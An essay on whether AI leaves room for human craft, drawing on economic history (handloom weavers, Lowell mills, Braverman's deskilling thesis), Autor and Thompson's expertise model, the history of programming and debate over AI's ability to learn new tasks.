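# Whether AI Leaves Room for Human Craft, and What Follows for Skills and Work

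## What craft is, and the argument that AI leaves no room for it

Craft is skilled work whose standards people learn through long practice and in which the worker's judgement shapes the result. Cabinet-making, surgery, programming and drafting contracts are all crafts in this sense. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over many particular skills, and people have built new skilled occupations on abilities the machines lacked. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question of whether they can keep doing so, because it makes possible cognitive automation, the use of machines for reasoning, writing, designing, diagnosing or deciding. These are largely the abilities people turned to when earlier machines took over lifting, weaving and calculating.

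### Skill that people cannot fully write down

The American sociologist Richard Sennett (2017), in *The Troubled Craftsman*, describes three people at work. A carpenter makes a fine cut for an inlay. A laboratory technician tries to work out whether six rabbits died because she gave an injection wrongly or because the procedure itself is at fault. A conductor rehearses one passage with an orchestra's strings repeatedly, alarming the manager who will have to pay the overtime. All three could get by with less. The carpenter would sell more furniture by working faster, and the technician could pass the problem to her boss. Sennett counts them as craftsmen because they care about good work for its own sake, and because their skill is a trained practice rather than a gift. By one common measure, a master carpenter or musician needs about ten thousand hours of practice. A beginner struggles to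 get the thing to work at all, but with more skill starts to see problems in the work, as the technician does.

Sennett's craftsman has a motive as well as a skill, but the dispute over AI is about skilled work that other people need and will pay for. AI does not threaten the motive, because people can go on making chairs for love long after they lose their customers to a factory.

A programmer tracing a fault shows what judgement means in such work. Suppose that an online shop occasionally charges a customer twice. The error log points to the payment code, and a beginner would start rewriting it. A more experienced programmer tries to reproduce the fault, fails, and then notices that all the complaints came from people on slow connections. She suspects that the customer's browser sends the order again when the reply is late, and that the payment code is correctly handling two orders. She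 could block any repeat charge within a minute, which is quick to write but will eventually turn away a customer who wants two. Or she could give each order its own identifier so that the system recognises a repeat, which means changing several other parts of the program. The choice depends on how the shop's customers behave, how long the program has to last and what other work is waiting, none of which is in the error log.

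If a colleague asked her why she looked at connection speeds, she could probably say only that it smelled like a timing problem. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described this kind of knowledge in 1966 when he wrote that "we know more than we can tell". This tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson give the examples of riding a bicycle, making a compelling argument and recognising a friend's face in a baby photograph.

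Manuals convey such knowledge badly. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) gives one reason, taken from the economic historian Joel Mokyr: a complete set of instructions for every technique would cost too much to write, so readers always have to fill gaps with judgement and experience. In Ide's investment banking example, a junior can complete a financial model by following a procedure, but somebody has to know which model suits the deal and which figure looks wrong even though it passed every check.

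Polanyi gives a deeper reason, which is that even the master does not know all the rules. An apprentice who watches and imitates picks up some that the master has never put into words. In the passage that the web magazine Front Porch Republic quotes, Polanyi adds that the apprentice must trust the master's way of working before being able to explain why it works. Some knowledge also makes sense only to someone who has already made the relevant mistakes. A recipe can mention that a custard should wobble, but as the publisher Stripe Press points out, a cook learns which wobble means "done" by overbaking a few.

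A craft therefore depends on an unbroken line of people. Stripe Press gives the example of Murano glass. After Napoleon conquered Venice in 1797 and dismantled its guilds, the industry collapsed within a generation, and nobody could easily revive the knowledge afterwards. Conquest may well have hurt the glassmakers in other ways too, so the case is only suggestive. Ide cites better evidence from Emanuel and colleagues, who used a large American company's office closures, and its later orders to return, to compare young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who did not. The engineers who sat near them received more feedback and later wrote better code. The comparison cannot separate tacit knowledge from plain advice, but it shows that physical proximity matters even in a trade whose whole product is written text.

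### Losing a task and losing an occupation

A job is a bundle of tasks. Autor and Thompson's radiologist reads X-rays, but also talks to patients, coordinates with other doctors, manages staff, writes up findings and keeps up with research. Machines take over tasks before they take over jobs. Programming is a good example of how much more a job can involve than a single task. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 literature review that put the share of developers' time spent coding at anywhere from 9% to 61%.

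Occupations do disappear, but seldom because machines can do every task in the job. Narayanan and Kapoor note that of the 270 occupations in the 1950 United States census, automation has eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Telegraph operators disappeared because people stopped sending telegrams.

That count is less comforting than it looks, because an occupation can keep its name and lose its craft. What matters is which tasks go. Expertise is scarce, task-specific knowledge that most workers do not have, and most jobs mix tasks that need it with tasks that do not. Autor and Thompson compare two clerical occupations that looked equally doomed forty years ago:

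| | Tasks that computers took over | Tasks that remained | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing, basic arithmetic | Complex reconciliation, problem-solving | Up 39% | Down 32% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock, calculating prices | Counting, stocking shelves | Down 13% | Up 175% |

When accounting clerks lost the easy part of their job, fewer people could do what remained, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the hard part of theirs, so many more people qualified and pay fell. Both cases fit a pattern that Autor and Thompson found across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, where a one-standard-deviation rise in the expertise an occupation required was associated with 18% higher wages.

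The inventory clerks were deskilled, which can mean that their job came to require less skill or that they lost skills they once had. Sennett is more concerned with what happens in the person's mind. When computer-assisted design replaced hand drawing in architecture schools, a young architect at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that architects fix a site in their minds by tracing it repeatedly, and lose this benefit when the computer redraws it for them. The physicist Victor Weisskopf complained to students who ran all their experiments on computers that the computer understood the answer and they did not. Sennett offers practitioners' testimony here but no measurements. Still, the mechanism is plausible given how tacit knowledge forms. If people build a skill through repetition, a machine that does the repetition for them removes their means of building it.

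The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that AI automates expertise in some tasks and works alongside experts in others, but cannot do both at once in the same task. A programmer may leave the search for the double charge entirely to AI, yet still work with it when she weighs the two repairs. The pessimistic argument is that such collaboration will not last and that no new craft will replace it.

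### The argument in three premises

1. After earlier automation, people still had abilities that machines lacked, and they built new crafts on them.
2. AI can take over cognitive ability in general, including the ability to learn new work.
3. The work that remains above the machines may demand abilities that people do not have.

Therefore people have no place left in which to build a new craft.

Premise 1 is about whole economies over long periods, so it can be true even though particular workers, such as the handloom weavers, were ruined. In *A World Without Work*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) explains the record by two opposing forces. Machines substitute for people in some tasks, and they complement people by raising the demand for their work in others. Earlier generations feared the substituting force and underrated the complementing force, which until now has been stronger. Premise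 1 therefore includes the optimists' account of the past, and it identifies the condition on which the good outcome depended: people had abilities that machines did not.

Premise 2 is decades old. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1948 that no labourer with a pick and shovel can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and that the new machines would similarly "devalue the human brain". Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints the passage, in which Wiener limited the forecast to the brain's simpler and more routine decisions. He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as some skilled carpenters had, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

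The present version of the argument removes most of that protection. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarises the case made by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI is spreading across professions and taking on more skilled work within each, and that the new jobs that would normally appear involve cognitive work that AI is also well placed to do. Premise 2 has to include the ability to learn because people could otherwise move to new tasks that machines couldn't do. A machine that learns new work from examples, including the tacit knowledge involved, can take on those tasks too.

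Susskind uses chess to illustrate how a partnership between people and machines ends. Garry Kasparov, who as world champion lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, took comfort in the thought that a person and a machine together would beat any machine alone, as happened at an online tournament in 2005. Then in 2017 Google's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and beat the best existing chess program without losing any of a hundred games, which left the human partner with nothing to add. On this account, better tools help workers only while the workers remain better placed than a machine to do the tasks in question. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, which the programmer's choice between two repairs lacks.

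Economists give Premise 3 less attention, but the accounting clerks are a mild example of it. As software took over the easier tasks, the job required more skill and fewer people qualified. Premise 3 extends this trend until the remaining work is so hard that few people, or none, can do it. The word "may" in the premise is important, because the clerks' history doesn't show that the trend continues that far.

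Premises 2 and 3 leave no room for craft for different reasons. The next job exists under both. Under premise 2 a machine does it, even though a person might be capable of it. Under premise 3 no machine does it, but people cannot do it either. Susskind's distinction between two kinds of technological unemployment is roughly similar. Unemployment is "structural" when there is not enough work for people to do, and "frictional" when there is work but people cannot take it up. In *Work, Out of Reach*, Susskind (2026) expects the frictional kind to matter most for now and in the medium run, and attributes it to mismatches of skill, place and identity. Premise 3 is harsher than any of these mismatches because it allows for work that people could not do even with training, whereas a person with the wrong skills can in principle retrain.

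The two premises are also in tension. If AI can take over all cognitive ability, there is no cognitive work too hard for machines that would be left for people to fail at. The argument is therefore stronger as a dilemma: either the machine can do the next job, or the job is so hard that people cannot do it either. The pessimist then has to show that people cannot do anything machines cannot. That would be true if machines and people had the same relative strengths and machines were better at everything, but not if machines failed at some things people find easy. And since premise 2 concerns cognitive ability, extending the conclusion to carpentry or nursing requires a further assumption about robots.

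### The reply that people move up

The main reply is that people will move up, as they have before, from doing a task to work that builds on or directs the machine that now does it. The two kinds of work mentioned most often are problem selection and steering. Problem selection is deciding which questions or projects are worth pursuing. Steering is setting a machine's goals, judging its output and deciding what to do with it. In the double-charge example, the machine would find the cause and write the repair, while the programmer would decide whether the fault deserved attention this week and whether to release the repair to real customers.

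Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, give the most developed version of this reply. They divide software work, and most other knowledge work, into deciding what to make, making it, and delivering a result that a person is accountable for. AI reduces the work of making. They argue that it does not reduce the work of deciding, because once every firm can delegate a certain decision to AI, that decision no longer gives any firm an advantage, and the valuable human decisions move up a level. They see no limit to this process, since software keeps growing more complex. Autor and Thompson, who take the pessimistic scenario seriously, also accept that somebody must decide which problems AI should solve and what values it should serve.

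According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has supported the same side with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest component limits the speed of a whole system. If a machine does a share *p* of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the old pace, the job gets at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. With nine tenths automated, the limit is ten times the old speed, and the person's tenth takes up all the time the job takes. The human part becomes the bottleneck, so doing it well matters more than before. But the law describes speed, not wages or the number of people at work. It also assumes that *p* stays below 1, which contradicts premise 2.

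The reply succeeds only if people are good at problem selection and steering, they can learn these skills, and someone will pay for them.

Being good at this work means doing it better than the machine, or at least adding something to what the machine does alone. Kasparov's human partner eventually failed this test. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that part of the work is accountability, which societies can choose to reserve for humans through norms and law even when the technical barriers disappear.

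Learning these skills is a separate difficulty, because the ability to pick a good problem seems purely tacit. Polanyi thought so. His model case of scientific knowledge, as *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* recounts, was the knowledge of someone approaching a discovery, who is convinced that there is something to find but cannot yet say what it is. If this sense comes from years of doing the work, people who can direct machines well today may owe the skill to tasks that their successors will never perform.

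Skill does not guarantee payment either. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that some of it may still be left to people, but only work that growth does not depend on. Sennett's carpenter is already in a similar position, because a furniture factory down the road threatens the shop even though nobody doubts the quality of the inlay.

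## What earlier automation did to skilled work

Premise 1 is broadly true over two centuries and across whole economies, because people did build new crafts after machines took over old ones. But people losing their craft to a machine also need to know how long the new crafts took to appear and who got to practice them.

### The handloom weavers

Handloom weaving, the most famous craft that machines destroyed, had earlier prospered because machines made spinning faster. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. The women who had spun by hand in their cottages lost their trade, and Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, suggest that their fate was perhaps even more brutal than the weavers' later one. But the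 cheap yarn increased demand for handloom weavers, because the power loom was not yet ready. In the "golden age" of handloom weaving, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver was said to earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

It did not last. Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for the British cotton industry show what followed:

| | Weekly pay of handloom weavers (old pence) | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
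|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | 184,000 | Very few |
| 1820 | 99 | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 75 | About 250,000 | At least 100,000 |

Most of the fall in pay came before the power loom had spread. In 1820 there were about seventeen handloom weavers for every power loom, so competition from power looms can hardly explain the whole fall. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up at home, and thousands had joined the trade while it paid well. The weavers' high earnings seem to have come more from a temporary shortage of weavers than from a skill that took years to learn. Power looms then kept pay from recovering. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

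Hand weavers' high pay had also hastened the adoption of the power loom. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, measures a loom's speed in picks, or passes of the shuttle across the cloth. A good handloom weaver averaged 65 picks a minute, while William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 managed only 35. The power loom was still profitable because factories ran it for longer hours and hired women to mind it at lower wages, and because the price of cloth was high enough to cover a hand weaver's earnings. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned no more than building labourers, a power loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to be worth installing, a speed that manufacturers did not reach until 1822. The calculation relies on reconstructed costs, but evidence from Ulster's linen industry supports it. Weavers there earned little, and their employers kept using handlooms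 until wages rose in the 1850s.

Few of the weavers could move up to factory work. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and they preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Many men also hated the idea of mill work, where they could no longer decide when to work. So they stayed at their looms and worked harder for less pay. By the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three or four times as much as a handloom weaver. Frame knitters, who made stockings in small workshops, suffered a similar decline after 1815.

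The gains to other workers came late. Acemoglu and Johnson find that even the real pay of factory cotton workers rose little between about 1820 and 1850, and that new kinds of task for workers became widespread only after that. Brown (1990) finds that when handloom weavers are included in the average, living standards in the industry improved only in the 1840s. Economic historians agree about the weavers' wages but disagree about wages in the rest of the economy, where a different price index shows larger gains.

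### What power-loom weavers had to learn

The power loom raised and lowered the threads, threw the shuttle and wound up the finished cloth. It could not replace an empty bobbin or repair a broken thread. Weavers had to do both while tending several looms, and learn to spot trouble before it spoiled the cloth.

Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, measures this skill by the share of time a loom is running. A beginner might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, and needed six months or more to reach full speed. In 1842, during a depression, the mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, began giving each weaver three looms instead of two. Even experienced weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the machines by about 15%. About eighteen months later, the looms were back at their old speed, and each weaver still had three.

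Bessen used the payroll of one weaving room to show that output per weaver rose by about 80% between 1835 and 1855. The room kept essentially the same looms throughout, so better machinery does not explain the improvement. Harder work is a more serious rival explanation, since historians have described the extra loom as plain exploitation, but the timing fits learning better. Weavers had the strongest reason to work hard in June and July 1842, when they had a third loom and still earned the old rate for each piece of cloth. Yet output per weaver showed no clear rise until early 1844, by which time the mills had cut the rate twice.

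A different group did much of this learning. *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen, 2003) reports that before 1842 Lowell's weavers were mostly literate New England farm girls who stayed only for a while. Afterwards the mills increasingly hired local people, including Irish immigrants who could not read. These new workers learned more slowly but stayed longer, so the mills could profit from training them.

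Bessen concludes in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* that mechanisation eliminated some weaving skills while making skill more valuable in the tasks that remained. This is good evidence for premise 1, though the new skill was modest. It took six months to learn, far less than the ten thousand hours of Sennett's master carpenter, and power-loom weavers had little say in what the cloth was like. The skill also brought little extra money at first, as hourly pay rose by less than 10% while output per weaver rose by about 80%.

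### Braverman's thesis and the shoe factory

Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, thought that managers brought about this sort of outcome deliberately. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that an employer buys a worker's time without knowing how much work it will yield, and that craftsmen who understand the job better than the manager can set their own pace. In his account, managers therefore study the craft, move its planning into an office and give the workers instructions, which lower-paid people can then carry out. Machines help because managers can build the instructions into them. Braverman's main modern example was the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal according to a program prepared elsewhere, taking over decisions that a machinist used to make at the bench.

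The thesis contains one claim about what happened to skill and another about why. American officials unintentionally collected good evidence on both in the 1890s, when Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor to compare hand and machine production. The department's agents recorded, operation by operation, how workers made hundreds of products by each method. One entry covers a hundred pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. The resulting study, *Hand and Machine Labor*, was published in 1899 and ran to nearly 1,600 pages.

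In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) matched the operations in 550 of these products and sorted the workers' job titles by skill. In almost 36% of operations, less skilled people did more of the work under the machine method. Braverman was therefore right that deskilling was widespread, although most operations did not show it.

The cause is harder to establish, because factory owners chose which operations to mechanise. If they tended to mechanise work that was losing skilled workers anyway, a simple comparison would overstate the machines' effect. To correct for this, Atack and colleagues used the verbs in descriptions of hand work. By the late nineteenth century, engineers knew how to mechanise only some kinds of action, whatever a particular owner wanted. By this method, steam and water power accounted for only about 16% of the deskilling, and the division of labour accounted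 for much more. A shoemaker who once made the whole shoe was replaced by several people who each did one small part, often still by hand.

That fits Braverman's thesis, in which the craft was divided up first and machines came second. But it does not show that managers divided the work in order to control it. Better transport had widened markets, and a shop that sells enough shoes can afford specialists even if its owner isn't seeking more control.

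The study also misses the learning that Bessen found at Lowell, because job titles would put an experienced power-loom weaver and a fairly new one in the same class of semi-skilled operatives. It compares ways of making the same product, so it leaves out most of the skilled work that factories created around production. Atack and colleagues cite figures from Katz and Margo that give some idea of how much of this work there was. Between 1850 and 1910, the share of skilled manual workers in American manufacturing fell by 17 percentage points, while the share of less skilled manual workers rose by only 7. The other 10 points must have gone to white-collar staff.

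The economist David Autor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2024), calls the new skills of the industrial era "mass expertise". Factories needed people who could weld, fit machine parts and calibrate instruments, and offices needed typists, bookkeepers and inventory clerks. These occupations came closer to being real replacements for the lost crafts, but bookkeeping and inventory work were among the jobs that computers began to automate next.

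### Why it matters which tasks the machine takes

The clerks in the previous section fared differently because computers took over the easy part of one job and the hard part of the other. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, turn this observation into a model with three assumptions:

1. Tasks form a ladder of difficulty. A worker with expertise *e* can do any task whose difficulty *t* is no greater than *e*, and nothing above it.
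2. Each worker in a job has to do every task in it that a machine does not. The hardest remaining task therefore decides who can enter.
3. Once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more.

Suppose a job consists of tasks with difficulties of 2, 5 and 8. If a machine takes over the hardest task, anyone with an expertise of 5 can do the job. More people enter, and pay falls towards what the newcomers could earn elsewhere. If the machine instead takes over the easiest task, the entry requirement stays at 8, but each worker can spend the whole day on the two harder tasks. Workers produce more and earn more, and people with less expertise cannot enter and push pay back down.

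The clerks' history follows this pattern. In 1980, inventory clerks earned $14.30 an hour in real terms and accounting clerks earned $13.07. By 2018, inventory clerks' pay had fallen to $12.43, while accounting clerks' pay had risen to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million.

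The model explains the pay of both groups well but their numbers less well. Taking away an accounting clerk's filing does not make the rest of the job harder, so it is not obvious why fewer people should qualify. Autor and Thompson argue that the job as a whole then requires more expertise, which rules out less expert clerks. They also acknowledge the simpler possibility that software made each clerk so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Demand probably also contributed to the growth in inventory clerks, because online retailers such as Amazon were building warehouses at the time.

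Two occupations might fit the idea by chance, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018, using software that represents meaning as numbers to identify which tasks had disappeared, survived or appeared. They classed a task as expert if its description used rare words from a particular field, such as plumbing or engineering.

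Pay rose in occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones, and fell in those that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones. Employment moved the opposite way. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks, however difficult those tasks were. To check cause and effect, the economists calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had simply lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The calculation used no information about later events, but it also predicted which occupations' pay would rise.

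The results help explain why pay in routine office and factory jobs did not consistently fall as computers spread. The same task can be the hard part of one job and a chore in another. In Autor and Thompson's example, proofreading is expert work for an editorial assistant but not for a professor, so proofreading software hurts the assistant and helps the professor.

The measure of expertise is based on specialised words in descriptions of work, so it will tend to miss tacit knowledge, which is a particular problem for craft. A description of a cabinet-maker's work might contain little more than "cuts and fits wooden parts". The measure predicts pay across the economy, but it could easily underrate an occupation whose skill depends mostly on the hands and eye.

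An average for an occupation also excludes the people who left the occupation. Accounting clerks who still had the job in 2018 earned a higher wage, but there were half a million fewer of them. In Autor and Thompson's model, automation always raises total output and always makes some workers worse off.

### Counting new work

The evidence so far concerns occupations that survived in some form. Premise 1 also depends on new tasks and occupations that call for human expertise. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

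The estimate comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and colleagues, 2024). The United States Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles, which its staff use to classify what people write on census forms. The economists compared successive editions to find new titles, excluding those that merely reworded old ones. The census does not report how many people hold each title, so they estimated employment from the share of titles in each broader occupation that were new.

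The exact percentage is therefore less reliable than the general finding. Some new titles only mark off a specialty within an older trade, so the skill itself may not be new. The figure also includes work that arose for reasons other than automation, such as changing tastes or an ageing population. "Sommelier" entered the official statistics in this period alongside "web designer" and "data scientist". Even so, if the true share were half as large, nearly a third of American workers would still be in specialties that nobody could have trained for in 1940.

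### How programmers automated programming

Programming is the clearest case of a craft that people rebuilt around the automation of its earlier tasks. In the early 1950s programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out directly. They had to track where each number was stored in memory, and adding an instruction in the middle of a program could mean renumbering much of the rest. Assembly languages removed some of this work by letting programmers write short names in place of numbers.

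The larger change came with compilers, which translate notation closer to ordinary mathematics into machine code. IBM released one for its new language FORTRAN in 1957. A scientist could now write a formula much as it would appear in a textbook, and the compiler produced the machine instructions. People at the time called this "automatic programming", a fair name then, because the compiler did most of what programmers had spent their time on. Many programmers doubted that a compiler could match their hand-written code. The compiler's code came close enough, and writing efficient machine code gradually became a specialty.

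Programmers developed a new craft in its place, one that their predecessors had barely needed. Once a thousand lines were easy to write, people wrote programs of a hundred thousand, and they had to learn how to divide a program into parts, keep a change in one part from breaking another, and make the whole program understandable to colleagues. The programmer who traced the double charge to slow connections was practising this craft. She could concentrate on customers and browsers because the work no longer required her to keep track of memory addresses.

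In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan says that software has gone through many waves of automation. Each raised productivity nearly tenfold, yet employment in software grew roughly 10,000-fold. That growth is less surprising than it sounds because the occupation started with almost nobody in it, but it does show that a tenfold gain in productivity need not mean a tenth as many programmers. Cheaper code made it worth writing software for purposes that would once have been far too expensive.

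Hanselman (2026), who has programmed for a living for 35 years, says in *Is the craft dead?* that coding with AI is the same kind of change as the move from assembly language to C, a higher-level language of the 1970s. But programming was an unusually favourable case, because demand for software kept growing and the occupation was so young that few people had spent a lifetime on the skills they lost. Compilers also follow fixed rules that people wrote and don't decide what a program should do, whereas AI, as Autor and Thompson stress, can learn unwritten rules from examples.

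### When the new crafts came, and to whom

The weavers had none of these advantages. Their trade employed hundreds of thousands of people before the machine arrived, and the power loom did not create enough other work for them nearby. New tasks became widespread about half a century after the weavers' golden age. Later technologies were slow too. Narayanan notes that factory owners took some forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Bessen writes in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that building the training institutions and labour markets for a major new skill has sometimes taken decades.

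After automation, the work often went to different people. Women lost hand spinning, and men took much of the prosperous weaving that followed. Women and children then replaced the men, and at Lowell, immigrants took over looms from farm girls. More recently, Autor and Thompson observe, factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became computer programmers. *New Frontiers* finds that until about 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office occupations, which a displaced worker might hope to enter. Since then, it has appeared mainly in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in poorly paid services.

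Premise 1 is therefore true, but it means much less security for an individual worker than for an economy. Each new craft also consisted of work that was closely related to what a machine had taken over, and that people could learn but the machine could not do. Power looms could not mend a broken thread, accounting software could not resolve an unusual discrepancy, and compilers could not choose what to compute.

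## Whether automating thinking differs from automating a trade

Earlier machines left gaps in which people could build new crafts. If premise 2 is right, AI will not leave such gaps for long, because it can learn the new work too. The history of earlier machines would then be a poor guide to what comes next.

### Amodei's four reasons

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, makes the fullest case that AI will affect work differently from earlier technologies. He uses farming to illustrate the normal pattern. Better tools first made farmers more productive, and even when machines did 90% of the job, farmers could do ten times as much of the other 10%. Eventually machines did nearly everything, and people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei doubts that AI will follow this pattern, for four reasons.

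One difference is speed. Within two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some of Anthropic's engineers. Workers and labour markets adapt more slowly than that. Amodei concedes that speed alone only makes the transition unusually painful, since employment could still recover.

Another difference is cognitive breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so if a machine took over only one of these fields, people could move to the other two, but AI is advancing in all three at once. Amodei also expects AI to be good at the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones, because it increasingly matches the whole range of human mental abilities. He calls it a "general labor substitute for humans".

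AI also tends to advance from lower to higher ability. In programming it went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and Amodei sees the same progression starting in other office work. Retraining helps people who lack a particular skill, but it helps much less if AI has overtaken their general ability. He fears that people overtaken in this way could become an underclass with very low wages or no work.

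His last reason is that developers fill AI's gaps quickly. Suppose a machine makes widgets but people still have to load the raw material, which takes 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand. The same workers can then make a hundred times as many widgets, and they keep their jobs. But AI companies look for such gaps, collect tasks the current model fails, and train the next model on them. For example, early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. Developers soon fixed this, though many people had thought the flaw was inherent in the technology.

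The speed of AI progress makes it harder for people to move to new work, but it doesn't eliminate that work. Breadth and gap-filling are more serious because they could leave people with no work to move to. As AI fills the gaps in its abilities, it takes over the tasks people still do in their present jobs, and its breadth lets it do the jobs they would move to next. Because AI advances from lower to higher levels of ability, people with lower ability would run out of options first.

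### Machines that learn what nobody can explain

Autor and Thompson argue that every automation, almost by definition, gave machines an ability that only humans had. They are answering the common claim that this makes AI different. Only people could sew clothes or analyse blood samples until someone built a machine for it. The Industrial Revolution also hurt skilled workers first. It made the trades that wheelwrights, cobblers and clockmakers had spent decades mastering much less valuable, and the factory work left for people was at first simple and gruelling.

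That history does not refute Amodei's point about ability, because machines took skilled work first. A cobbler who lost his trade could still mind a machine, which took less skill than making a shoe. If AI takes the easier work first, the people it displaces will have to move to harder work.

Autor and Thompson do think AI is new in one respect, its ability to learn from examples. Programmers used to have to specify every step, so they could not automate a skill whose rules nobody could state. A machine-learning system starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers. It makes a prediction about an example, compares the prediction with the correct answer, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, its predictions can follow a rule that no one wrote down. Autor and Thompson contrast this with older diagnostic software that used, say, ten variables. More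 data helped that software weigh the ten more precisely, but it could not identify an eleventh that also mattered.

The programmer who traced the double charge could not fully explain her hunch, but a machine does not need her explanation. Given enough old fault reports and the repairs that eventually worked, it could learn to connect similar clues with similar causes. It usually could not explain the connection either, a limit of computers that Autor calls "Polanyi's revenge."

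Machines can acquire tacit knowledge in this way only if it leaves a trace in data. Programmers leave a great deal of text and code, but carpenters leave almost no record of how the chisel felt. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan lists the tacit knowledge of doctors and lawyers among the things people still have to make available to AI models. Training also works best where there is a reliable way to tell good results from bad. A program can be tested, but there is no comparable test for whether a small online shop should pay for the more thorough of two repairs.

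Both limits come from missing examples and feedback. They can last a long time, but they are no reason to think a skill is safe merely because nobody can put it into words.

### The lump of expertise fallacy

The "lump of labour fallacy" is the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do leaves less for people. Autor and Thompson call a similar mistake in the debate about AI the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is only a limited amount of new expertise to master. They point out that economists have worried about the opposite problem, that researchers need ever longer to learn what is already known before they can add to it. Inventions also create activities that nobody had imagined. Aircraft crews did not exist before aircraft, and the ancient Greeks would still have had no penicillin if they had automated everything they did.

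All this is true, but Amodei agrees that the amount of work is not fixed, so he does not commit the lump of labour fallacy. He argues that machines will learn the new expertise too, which could be true even if there were always more things worth learning. The evidence about researchers helps the pessimist a little, because the longer people take to become experts, the more time a machine has to learn the same skills first.

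Autor and Thompson do not claim that the fallacy settles the matter, and they accept that new expertise may appear too slowly to make up for the losses or be inaccessible to people who lost their old work. They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

### When machines learn new tasks faster

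Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes two people who base the pessimistic argument on how fast AI learns. The economist Anton Korinek says that intelligent machines will learn any new job and do it more efficiently than people, who will have "nothing to switch to". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that AI could end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs".

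The argument depends on how much experience a machine needs to learn a new task. If it needs thousands of human examples, people must do the task for some time and leave a record before the machine can take over. But if it can learn the task from as little experience as a person needs, and at no greater cost, new tasks will go to machines almost as soon as they appear, and inventing more of them would not preserve work for people.

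ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based computer games, tests this kind of learning. The games come without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. In March 2026, the best AI systems still scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

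ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, had also asked some 500 members of the public to play. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished. Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) stresses how much the score depended on the set-up and notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. The comparison with people also comes from the more favourable set-up. The run behind that comparison cost $17,332, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The same money would have bought more than 1,300 human attempts, so Astra learned with less trial and error than people but at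 a much higher cost.

Most importantly, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects the model to have plenty of trouble there. A lawyer may wait years to find out whether a clause was well drafted, and even then other lawyers may disagree. The result therefore shows that unfamiliarity alone no longer protects a small task with quick feedback, but it leaves open how fast a machine could learn a whole trade.

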